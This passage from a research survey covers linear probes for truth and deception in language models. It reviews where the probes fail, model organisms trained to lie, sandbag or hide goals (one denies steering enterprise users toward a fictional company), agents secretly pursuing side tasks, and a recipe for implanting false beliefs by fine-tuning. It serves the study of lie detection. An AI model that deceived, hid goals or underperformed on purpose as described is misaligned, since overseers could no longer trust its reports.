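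In the other set, called expectation-inverted, the prompt tells the model to "pretend" to be a dishonest person making statements about the world, and the reply is a true or false statement from an existing collection. A true statement goes against the instruction, so Ying and colleagues label it as the lie. That choice is debatable, and it affects how to read the score. On these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked compliance with the user would have 1. A score near 0.55 matches neither. A probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on ordinary statements, so it had partly learned the reverse of truth.

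Training a model as an assistant seems to widen the gap between sycophantic lies and plain falsehoods. Fact-trained probes detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 on the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, which had not had this training. The AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59 on the assistant versions with the same probe settings. Two Qwen models showed a similar drop, but only when the fitting method penalised large weights more heavily.

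### Why a probe trained on every kind succeeds

Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the sets together, including both sets of lies. On held-out examples, it did about as well on each set as the best single-set probe. So there is a direction that works on every set, but training on any one set did not find it.

To see how this can happen, suppose that a direction *g* separates honest from dishonest replies in every domain, while a direction *s* does so only for plain facts. A probe fitted to plain facts can use any mixture of the two,

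$$\text{score} = a\,(g \cdot h) + b\,(s \cdot h),$$

because both parts point the right way on its training data. If *b* is large, the *s* part drowns out the *g* part on sycophantic lies, where *s* carries no information. Adding sycophantic lies to the training set makes a large *b* costly, so the fit relies more on *g*.

Ying and colleagues tested the joint probe on new examples of the kinds of lie it had trained on, and they warn that a new type of deception may still evade a broadly trained detector. The general direction may also be only a sum of narrower ones. When they added directions to Llama-8B's activations, the domain-specific directions raised the gap in log-probability between a right and a wrong answer by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, but they fit the idea that the model makes little use of the general direction.

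### Constructing a probe that fails on a chosen domain

Failed transfer shows that a particular probe is poor, but not whether the activations contain directions that work only on some domains. Ying and colleagues looked for such directions by erasing information from the activations and testing what a new probe could still detect.

Their first procedure, Stratified INLP, builds on an older method called iterative nullspace projection. It begins with the directions that all domains share:

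1. Fit a probe to all domains together and scale its weights to a vector *v* of length 1.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, replacing *h* with *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat.

The first direction found this way had an accuracy ranging from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on lies about insider trading, and the next four also worked across domains. The procedure then removes directions that only some groups of domains share. The main text and the appendix give different counts of these directions. Finally, it fits probes to one domain at a time. Most of the resulting directions were accurate on their own domain and close to chance on every other.

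The second procedure comes closer to producing a narrow failure, in which a direction works on most domains and fails on one. It uses LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), which changes the activations as little as possible while removing everything a linear classifier could use to predict a given label. Ying and colleagues used it to erase truth information for one kind of statement, such as fictional statements, and retrained probes on the other kinds. Each probe remained perfect on its own kind of statement but fell to chance on the erased kind. On the remaining kinds, some probes transferred well to several and failed on others, depending on which kind had been erased.

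One might object that these probes read altered activations, not the model's own. But the alteration has the form *Ah* + *c*, with a fixed matrix *A* and a fixed vector *c*, so

$$w \cdot (Ah + c) = (A^\top w) \cdot h + \text{constant}.$$

An ordinary linear probe with weights *A*ᵀ*w* would give the same classifications on the unmodified activations. Llama therefore contains linear features that separate true from false on several domains but carry no information about truth on a chosen one. The theorems about consistency without labels did not show that a linear probe could express such faulty features.

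The construction still differs from the case of infant drug doses because the erased domain is a whole kind of truth, not a small subject, and the probes fall to chance there instead of reversing. Reversal seems easy to produce from here, since subtracting enough of a domain-specific direction from a general probe should flip its outputs on that domain and mostly add noise elsewhere. Ordinary training may not produce such a probe, however, as Ying and colleagues note that fitting probes to individual datasets does not naturally produce these highly specific directions.

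### Predicting transfer from the weights

Researchers usually compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their weight vectors, but this may not show whether the probes give similar verdicts. The cosine treats all 8,192 dimensions of Llama-70B's activations equally, while Ying and colleagues estimate that their data vary appreciably along fewer than 100. Weights in the other dimensions dominate the cosine but have almost no effect on the verdicts.

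The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this. For a probe *w*<sub>A</sub> trained on one dataset and a probe *w*<sub>B</sub> trained on the target dataset, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations on the target data. The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, so the whole expression is simply the correlation between those scores on the target data. Across all pairs of datasets it predicted the first probe's AUROC on the target almost perfectly, with an *R*² of 0.98, against 0.56 for the ordinary cosine.

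Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why the relationship is so close to a straight line. Let *s* be the gap between the average scores of true and false statements, divided by the typical spread within each group. If the groups are equally large and their scores follow bell curves, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}},$$

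where *Φ* is the cumulative normal distribution. The second formula also requires that the target probe separate the groups well. Both quantities level off at large *s* in nearly the same way, so plotting one against the other gives almost a line. An AUROC of 0.55 corresponds to a Mahalanobis cosine of about 0.09, and an AUROC of 0.76 to about 0.45. The *R*² stayed above 0.93 across three models, several layers and 24 datasets, some of which had nothing to do with truth. It fell to 0.84 in simulations with unbalanced classes, and to 0.79 when the target probe was a simple difference of averages, the method Marks and Tegmark used.

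Using this measure to discover failures has two drawbacks. *Σ* needs only activations, but training *w*<sub>B</sub> requires labelled examples from the target domain, and anyone who has those can measure the first probe's AUROC directly. The follow-up suggests training *w*<sub>B</sub> with an unsupervised method such as CCS, which would remove the need for labels but bring back the risk that CCS has found something other than truth. The measure also averages over the whole target dataset, so if two probes disagree on one statement in a thousand, their scores will still correlate strongly.

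### Layers, negation and harder statements

Probes trained on the same statements can classify claims correctly at one layer and in reverse at another. Poulis and colleagues trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple claims about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on new claims of the same form. But on negated claims, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0. A feature that represented only whether the city and country belong together would produce this result. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked on both forms.

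In 2024 Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed that truth occupies two dimensions, a general one and one that flips when a sentence contains a negation. They analysed a single layer, the twelfth in this model. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the flipping direction accounts for about 38% of the truth-related variation and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounts for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominates. The two-dimensional account therefore seems to describe one stage of the computation.

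Harder statements cause failures that choosing a better layer does not fix. Poulis and colleagues wrote claims that an exact number of the cities on a list are in a given country. They used the same cities as before, so gaps in the model's knowledge of geography can't explain the difference. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The failures began with lists of three. Similarly, probes trained on sums with two operations stayed below 0.65 on sums with three.

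The score of 0.82 shows that the activations hold some information about the longer lists that the first probe missed. But it is well below the near-perfect scores on simple claims, so the model may not have finished counting by the full stop. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model could answer the harder questions itself, and their harder statements are also longer. Their largest model has about 9 billion parameters, and a larger one might handle longer lists.

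Adding an instruction to the prompt can also make truth probes fail. Probes trained without the question "Is the following correct?" lost accuracy sharply at some layers when it was placed before a claim. On simple factual tasks, new probes fitted with the question present also had weights almost perpendicular to those of the old probes, but that comparison used the ordinary cosine, which can exaggerate such differences.

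### Lies about hazardous knowledge

Tests of lying are harder to build than lists of facts, because someone has to establish what the model believes. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar, Laurito et al., 2025) is now a common choice. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest answers that four open models produced themselves. The most difficult dataset uses hazardous questions, such as ones about biosecurity. After the model shows that it can answer a question, it is asked in a separate conversation whether it knows the answer, and saying no counts as a lie.

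In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) compare the benchmark's standard layer-20 probe for Llama-3.3-70B with one they trained the same way at layer 40. Both probes were trained on the same statements made under an honest and a deceptive instruction.

| What the model lies about | AUROC, layer 20 | AUROC, layer 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Itself, in a game of persuasion | 1.00 | 0.97 |
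| Facts, when told to deceive | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Insider trading | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Answers to hazardous multiple-choice questions | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Whether it knows a hazardous answer | 0.12 | 0.94 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.78 |

Moving the probe to layer 40 fixed the reversal on hazardous knowledge but caused another on insider trading. Someone choosing a layer by average performance would have accepted the change.

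In the original benchmark, only a probe trained on Liars' Bench itself detected the lies about hazardous knowledge. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) found much the same on a Mistral model. They tried five kinds of probe, some more flexible than a linear one, at two depths in the model. All were trained on other lies, and all scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Probes trained on half of the dataset and tested on the other half scored 0.94 and 0.95. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a direct fabrication in the opposite way to a false denial of hazardous knowledge.

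A simpler explanation may be that the reversal at layer 20 and the success at layer 40 both come largely from how each probe scores "I do not know". On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, but only 135 of the 2,000 honest answers do. A rule that ignored the activations and called every denial of knowledge a lie would have an AUROC of 0.916. The opposite rule would have an AUROC of 0.084, close to the layer-20 probe's 0.12. A probe trained on the benchmark could use the same cue, so its high score is weak evidence that it detects lying.

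To remove the cue, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies and 112 honest answers, all worded "I do not know the answer." The layer-40 probe's AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.78. Even 0.78 is not much better than luck, since one random direction in 40 scored above 0.73. They also built a direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denial. It scored 0.79 on Llama and 0.84 on Mistral. On Gemma it did no better than random directions, though that test had only 34 lies. The lies and the honest denials still answer different questions, so the topic might explain some of the separation.

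The layer-40 probe usually scored the lies above the honest answers in that dataset, with an AUROC of 0.94, but it flagged none of the 139 lies when its threshold was set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary requests. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) also reports errors in the labels for the harm-pressure setting, from which these questions come.

### Different lies, different probes

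In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a standard deception probe for Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.689, but it ranged from 0.984 on a game of persuasion to 0.374 on a dataset where pressure in the prompt leads the model to contradict facts it knows. They then trained probes with different pairs of instructions, such as ones asking the model to conceal something or to give in to pressure. The best single probe, chosen on a small validation set, averaged 0.721.

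Picking the best probe separately for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the choice used the test results. Probes trained on part of each test dataset had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A linear probe can therefore separate lies from honest answers in nearly every setting when trained on labelled examples from that setting. However, it might rely on cues as shallow as the words of a denial.

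Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that probes trained on spontaneous lies, which the model told without instructions, detected instructed lies better than probes trained on instructed lies detected spontaneous ones. On Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on spontaneous lies reached 98% balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed) on instructed lies. The best probe trained on instructed lies reached 89% on spontaneous ones. When the task was to tell fabrications, omissions and honest answers apart, a probe trained on instructed lies identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications. Most training sets consist of instructed lies because they are easy to produce, but a deployed model would usually lie without being told to.

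Lies that come from training are even harder to detect. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. One believes that its user is female and chooses feminine grammatical forms when translating into French, but says that it has no information about the user's gender. The researchers confirmed such beliefs in the model's written reasoning. Three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 on lies told because of a prompt, but only 0.50 to 0.65 on the model organisms. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected organisms whose reasoning revealed the belief.

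### Whether broader training data closes the gaps

These probes may have failed because their training data had too little variety, and Al Zami and colleagues' results give this explanation some support. Probes trained on one dataset had an average AUROC of 0.73 on the others, while probes trained on all but the test dataset averaged 0.85. Leaving out the hazardous-knowledge set raised the second average to 0.92.

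In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, half of them containing a falsehood. To avoid guessing at the model's beliefs, they mostly used falsehoods that the transcript itself exposes, such as a reply that misreports a tool's output. In most families, a user asks a follow-up question like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model's "Yes" or "No" may be true or false. They trained four kinds of probe on these transcripts, ranging from averaged linear probes to a small transformer that reads six layers at once.

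The resulting probes did well on some tasks far from their training data. In SHADE-Arena, where an AI agent secretly pursues a side task while doing its assigned work, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On politically sensitive questions that Chinese models often answer falsely, all four kinds of probe reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Performance in SHADE-Arena was still rising at 153,000 training examples, but training sets of every size drew equally on all 28 families, so this result shows only the effect of adding data, not of adding variety.

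Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested answer-switching, which resembles the sycophancy test that fact-trained probes failed. A model answered a question the same way ten times, then received a hint that pointed to another answer. The transformer probe distinguished switched answers from unswitched ones almost perfectly on Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more. But it read the activations after the model was asked whether it would have given the same answer without the answer key, and the model's own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" to that question worked nearly as well. Ying and colleagues' probes read only the answer itself, with no follow-up question.

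In the hidden-goal tests, the researchers used seven of Cooney and colleagues' model organisms and one of their own, and trained a new probe on each organism's activations. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on the two that conceal a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 on one that deliberately underperforms in English-language maths. These figures are not directly comparable with Cooney and colleagues' balanced accuracies, which depend on a threshold. Here too the model's answer probabilities did as well as the probes, with a median of 0.913 against the probes' 0.908.

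Training probes on more varied data has not always helped. When Moustafa and colleagues trained probes on fabrications, omissions and exaggerations together, the mixture was not the best training set for any of their tests. They used only 1,000 examples, so the result is weak evidence about a dataset the size of FIBS. FIBS includes four of the Liars' Bench settings in its training data, so a good score on those settings would not show that its probes generalise to them.

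The low score on the maths organism may not be due to a flaw in the probe. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 after an example of the deliberate underperformance appeared in the conversation. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that without such a reminder the model does not believe it has the goal, in which case its denial is sincere.

Their own model organism raises the same difficulty more sharply. When the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer, the model steers questions about computer hardware towards a fictional company and denies doing so. It behaves normally for free-tier customers. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to enterprise customers, with a false-alarm rate of 2%. When a free-tier customer asked about the goal, the probe flagged 2% of the denials. The model may have no such goal to disclose when it serves free-tier customers, but an auditor who tested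 it only as one would still draw the wrong conclusion about how it treats enterprise customers.

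## Models whose answers or beliefs are known to be false on one subject

The failures described so far were found because someone happened to test the right subject. To measure how well a detection method works, researchers need models in which they already know where the divergence is, so that they can count how much of it the method finds. Researchers create most of these models through deliberate training, but one group is ordinary commercial models that misstate politically sensitive facts.

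In some of these models, only the output is false. Their activations may still contain the correct answer, and a good truth probe should find it. Other models seem to hold a false belief as well.

| Test model | Output on the chosen subject | Apparent belief |
|---|---|---|
| "Quirky" models, when the prompt names Bob | Often false | True for most kinds of question |
| Models trained on documents that assert a false fact | False | False, unless the fact is absurd |
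| A model trained to accept any fact in a tagged part of its prompt | False | Probably false, but less firmly held |
| Qwen models asked about censored Chinese topics | Often false, sometimes correct | Mostly true, on indirect evidence |
| Models trained to hide a habit | False denials of the habit | True |
| Models trained to hide a belief about the user's gender | Denials of knowing the gender | An unfounded belief that the user is female, or male |

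### Bob's mistakes

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which produced 96 models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to make a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob.

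On addition problems, for instance, Bob accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high. He judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it lies east of Greenwich, so he is right about Tokyo and wrong about New York and Sydney. Because Bob is often right by accident, Mallen and colleagues scored their main test only on questions where his answer differs from Alice's. On those questions, a probe that follows the truth has an AUROC of 1, and one that follows the model's output has an AUROC of 0.

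They trained linear probes on Alice's prompts alone, where the correct answer and the model's output always match. The two properties are therefore aliased in the training data, and the Bob prompts show which one a probe has picked up. Probes in the middle layers mostly followed the truth. Probes in later layers sometimes followed the output, much as Jayabahu's ally-fitted probes did in the late layers of Gemma. The late-layer probes that followed the output are useful test cases because they fail on a known set of inputs while the correct answer is still available elsewhere in the model.

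Someone who has no Bob prompts needs another way to choose a layer. Mallen and colleagues suggest taking the earliest layer whose AUROC on held-out Alice prompts rises at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's does. If the best layer reaches 0.96, for example, the rule selects the first layer to reach about 0.94. They express a probe's success as the share of a performance gap that it recovers:

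$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{probe}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor comes from a probe trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts, and the ceiling comes from a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and applied them to the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.79, compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, recovering 75% of the gap.

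The results behind these averages vary widely. In the harder test, the same method recovered 92% of the gap on hemispheres but only 40% on science questions. The measure is unreliable on state and provincial capitals because fine-tuning hardly taught the models Bob's mistake, so the floor (0.89) and ceiling (0.93) are close together.

CCS, which needs no labels, rarely switched to following the output when trained on Alice's easy questions, and it recovered 54% of the gap. It recovered only 15% when Mallen and colleagues trained it on all the questions, including Bob's, so being able to learn from unlabelled questions did not help. But a detector that looked for unusual activations separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95.

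The model may not be saying anything false when it answers as Bob, because several of the question sets ask "Does Bob think that" a given city is a capital, or that a given author wrote a book. An answer that matches Bob's mistaken opinion is correct for those questions. The models are still useful for testing probes, because both the fact and Bob's opinion are known. The divergence follows a name instead of a subject, which lets the tester set the divergence mass to any value by choosing how many prompts name Bob.

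### Implanting a false fact

The models in *Believe It or Not* have a false belief as well as a false output, or at least behave as if they do. The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning, which works as follows:

1. They write a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the false fact is true, with supporting background and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, then drafts ideas for each type, writes the documents and revises them once. They average about 500 tokens.
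3. The researchers mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tune Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture, using the same next-word objective as in its original training.

Each synthetic document begins with a marker that the model does not learn to produce. Without the marker and the web pages, the model tends to bring up the new fact in unrelated conversations. Generating the documents with a cheap model costs about $80 per fact.

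The implanted facts come in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Example | Conflict with what the model knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts reports of recent events |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts technical knowledge |
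| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the model's original training data end.

The models applied most of the 24 false facts as well as repeating them. One had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and it used the higher temperature when asked to write code for a smart oven. Telling models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should reason from first principles reduced belief only slightly. Four rounds of argument with another model did not change most of their answers. Beliefs in the egregious facts were much less robust. Success in implanting a false belief depended largely on how probable the original model had found the false answer, with an *r*² near 0.6 on most measures.

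The researchers then trained ordinary truth probes on 200 general-knowledge questions and checked that the probes worked on other simple statements. For each question about an implanted fact, they wrote one statement with the implanted answer and another with the original answer. They counted a reversal only if the probe classified the first as true and the second as false. Most implanted facts had a high reversal rate, but the most blatantly false ones did not.

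This is very close to the narrow failure, because the probe is right about ordinary facts and reversed on one small subject. In the earlier notation, *p* is very small and *q* is near 1. But if the probe is meant to detect what the model believes, it may be working correctly.

The same probes also gave reversed readings when the researchers had not fine-tuned the models but had only stated the false claim in a persuasive system prompt. Those models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so a reversed reading does not show that a model will keep a belief when questioned about it.

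### The probe trained on 59 domains

The ordinary probes were trained without any implanted falsehoods. The researchers also tested whether a probe trained on known implanted falsehoods could detect new ones. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. The statements about each fact formed one domain, for a total of 60. The researchers trained a linear probe to separate true from false on 59 domains, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until each domain had been held out.

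The training set includes the 20 implanted truths because, if every implanted fact were false, a probe could succeed by detecting traces of the fine-tuning. The probe must instead separate implanted falsehoods from implanted truths in a way that also works on ordinary facts.

The probe correctly classified most of the implanted falsehoods as false. It missed all the events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. The post-cutoff misses are unsurprising, since the model had never learned anything that contradicted those events. The pre-cutoff misses are more worrying because they occurred even though the original training data contained the real events. Leaving the implanted truths out of the training set made the pre-cutoff events easier to detect, but the probe still classified some of them and all the post-cutoff events as true.

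*Believe It or Not* describes the missed facts as linearly indiscriminable from genuine knowledge, which may be too strong. A direction fitted to 59 other domains did not work on these facts, but one fitted to examples from the omitted domain might work. That possibility is of little practical help, because anyone searching for an unknown falsehood has no labelled examples of it.

The successes are ambiguous too, because a model could represent a fact differently without disbelieving it. The synthetic documents contained more words suggesting surprise than ordinary web pages, and an analysis of the probe's components suggested that it responded partly to how normal a statement seemed. Such a probe might classify surprising truths as false along with implausible falsehoods.

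### Supplying the false fact in the prompt

Implanting false facts separately requires a fine-tuning run for each one, so testing a detector on a hundred narrow subjects would take a hundred models. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, try to use one model for many facts. They train it on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a prompt that states its fact inside a special tag. At test time, they put an unfamiliar false fact in the tag and use the model as a normal chatbot.

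The belief rate is the share of responses that act on the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about unfamiliar facts, the rate for Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. These test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rate was lower on facts from two public datasets. The beliefs were also weaker than individually implanted ones when users pushed back.

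Behaviour alone can't show whether the model believes the fact or has only learned to act as if it does, so Sutradhar and Roger also translated its middle-layer activations into words and measured how strongly terms such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These terms appeared when the original model received a false fact. In the trained model, they appeared about as strongly for a false fact in the tag as for a true one.

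They then added reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose further and matched individual implantation on some tests. But this training rewarded almost exactly what the belief rate measures, so the model may have learned to stop mentioning the tag without believing the fact any more firmly. Sutradhar and Roger give this warning themselves. It also applies to other test models, because a good score on a measure of belief is weaker evidence once training has targeted that measure.

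This design could be useful for work on truth probes because a researcher could switch a divergence on and off in one model by changing a line of the prompt. Sutradhar and Roger, however, built it to study how models behave when they have false beliefs about their situation.

### Censored topics in Chinese models

Training a model to be wrong may leave traces that make it unusually easy to detect. To avoid this, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) uses models that their developers had already trained to censor political topics, mainly Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. Both models often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong and the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but sometimes answer correctly.

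The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, 960 in all. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and another model graded the answers for accuracy. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average grades, using 10 for development and 90 for testing. Refusals received a middling grade, so this procedure favoured questions that Qwen3-32B answered falsely over questions it refused to answer.

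To get the correct answers, they sampled 20 responses per question from GPT-4.1-mini and split them into single facts. They kept facts that appeared at least three times and that a different model judged correct. The test set has more than 1,500 such facts. Some could still be wrong, although GPT-4.1-mini did not have the Chinese models' censorship training.

A typical response from Qwen3-32B mentioned 45% of the relevant facts, and 37% of its responses contradicted at least one. For the smaller model, the figures were 14% and 45%. When Casademunt and colleagues pooled ten responses per question, the smaller model stated about 26% of the facts more often than it contradicted them. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics, that share rose to 73%. The new data did not contain the missing facts, so the model must already have known them.

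To test lie detectors, the researchers labelled a response truthful if it scored above 50 out of 100 for honesty, mentioned more than half the facts and contradicted none. They labelled it untruthful if it scored 50 or less and mentioned at most half the facts, whether or not it contradicted any. They excluded all other responses. The table gives balanced accuracy and the share of truthful responses that each method wrongly flagged.

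| Method | Qwen3-32B: accuracy | Qwen3-32B: false alarms | Qwen3-VL-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-VL-8B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini judges the response | 91.8% | 6.1% | 96.3% | 6.5% |
| The model judges it as another model's response | 86.3% | 8.3% | 83.2% | 29.0% |
| The model says whether its own response was inaccurate | 75.3% | 27.0% | 34.4% | 51.6% |
| Linear probe | 71.3% | 43.0% | 82.7% | 3.2% |

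The censored models recognised most of their own false answers as false when the prompt attributed those answers to another model. This is better evidence of knowledge than an occasional correct answer. Asking the models to confess was less reliable, and the smaller model confessed to inaccuracy more often after truthful responses than after untruthful ones.

The probe was trained on plain statements, such as one about the blue whale, that followed an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. Casademunt and colleagues set its threshold to flag 1% of responses to ordinary requests, but it flagged 43% of Qwen3-32B's truthful responses on the censored topics. The subject itself seems to have shifted the probe's scores.

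On the smaller model, the probe did almost as well as the model's own judgement. But the reported percentages suggest that this model gave only about 31 truthful responses, so the false-alarm rates are rough. On the 10 development questions, the probes had an AUROC of just 0.55 and 0.56 on the two models, barely better than guessing. Casademunt and colleagues take the probes' success on the test questions as further evidence that the models represent the truth of what they censor. The development scores make that evidence look weaker, but Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes did very well on similar questions, so the models probably do contain the information.

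### Why belief is hard to establish

Calling a false answer a lie requires a claim about what the model believed when it gave that answer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers usually infer this belief from the model's behaviour in a different context, and that changing the context may change the belief.

In one experiment, a system prompt told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, and Gemini was very hard to talk out of this under ordinary questioning. But when prompts from the MASK benchmark gave it a fictional role, telling it to stop roleplaying almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. Both cases began with a system prompt assigning a false identity, but Gemini's false statement may have been sincere in the first and acted in the second.

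Even a deliberate wrong answer may not be an attempt to deceive. In another example, the prompt asked for a single-letter answer to a question about viruses and included the claim that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan. A test that checked only the letter would label this a lie, even though the response disclosed that the answer was deliberately wrong.

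Smith and colleagues raise two points that apply to the test models above. Training a model to answer wrongly after a trigger, such as Bob's name, might teach it to say something it knows is false, or that the trigger changes which answer is right. Mallen and colleagues' results suggest that the correct answer is still present in the activations, but it would be circular to use probes to establish what a model believes and then use that belief to evaluate probes. Implanted facts have the same problem, because someone still has to check whether the training produced a belief, using the same checks as for any other belief. The model trained on the inverse cube law, for example, used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

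Smith and colleagues take the practical view that a model believes something to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour. A belief in this sense need not correspond to any single signal that a probe could read. The actions of people and animals often help reveal their beliefs, but a chatbot's only actions are further statements. If two of its statements conflict, nothing shows which one reflects its real belief. Smith and colleagues suggest that AI agents, which use tools and pursue tasks, may provide better evidence of their beliefs.

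The objection is most damaging to tests of lie detectors. A researcher can find out whether a truth probe is wrong about Dustin Johnson by comparing its reading with what Johnson did, without knowing what the model believes. The model's belief matters afterward, when the researcher has to decide whether the error is in the probe or the model.

### Belief-verified model organisms

Cooney and colleagues accept much of this objection. They surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Some developers had checked only that the model showed the desired behaviour. Even the strongest open example, a model that was supposed to believe its user was female, assumed the user was male in 23% of new test cases.

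The researchers made their own 13 organisms by training each of seven hidden behaviours into two Qwen reasoning models and excluding one version that did not lie consistently. One organism invents academic citations when asked about AI safety, while another subtly promotes itself over competing models. For each organism, they described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the model's responses to about 2,000 synthetic questions mixed with ordinary trivia, and had a second model make small corrections. They then removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the original model on the corrected responses, including the written reasoning.

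The researchers tested for belief in two ways. They discarded responses whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief. But the organisms had trained on examples of reasoning that showed the belief and might only be reproducing it, so the researchers also wrote new tasks in which the belief mattered but wasn't mentioned. The gender organisms acted on their belief in 60% of these tasks on the older Qwen model and 78% on the newer one. The organisms that deliberately do badly at English-language maths reasoned about doing so in 94% of their tasks, some of which disguised the maths as a puzzle in a job interview. A model could often give a reasonable answer without using the belief, so the researchers did not aim for 100%.

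The gender organisms also show why a test must specify whether it concerns truth or belief. If the conversation contains no clue to the user's gender, the model is accurate when it denies knowing the gender, but the denial contradicts the model's belief. A lie detector should flag this denial, while a probe for truth about the world should not.

This verification does not remove the circularity. Cooney and colleagues point out that showing that a model believes something other than what it says is already a form of lie detection, so their test set can include only lies that some method can detect. They detected these lies by reading the models' written reasoning, so the tests provide little information about models whose reasoning does not reveal that they are lying.

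A follow-up test helps explain why the other detectors failed. The researchers gave the original models the gender organisms' system prompt without fine-tuning them. A probe that reads the model's reply to "did you lie?" still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its later decline. The standard deception probe and the detector based on output probabilities were near chance even without fine-tuning, which suggests they could not detect this kind of lie to begin with. The choice of threshold also contributed. Across the organisms, the standard probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 but a median AUROC of 0.75, so its scores separated lies from honest answers better than its threshold did.

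The organisms learned by imitating prompted models, so their lies may resemble prompted lies more than they resemble lies that would emerge unplanned during training. The researchers did not train any of the organisms to evade the detectors.

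## Testing a probe subset by subset

Someone auditing a new probe doesn't know in advance where it fails, so the most direct approach is to divide the test data into slices and score the probe on each one. The auditor can define the slices beforehand or use an algorithm to find groups of errors that have something in common.

### Slices named in advance

The failures described earlier suggest defining subsets by subject, format (such as negation), speaker, difficulty (such as the number of steps) and stakes. For example, comparing the probe's results on plain and negated claims would have exposed the reversal in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

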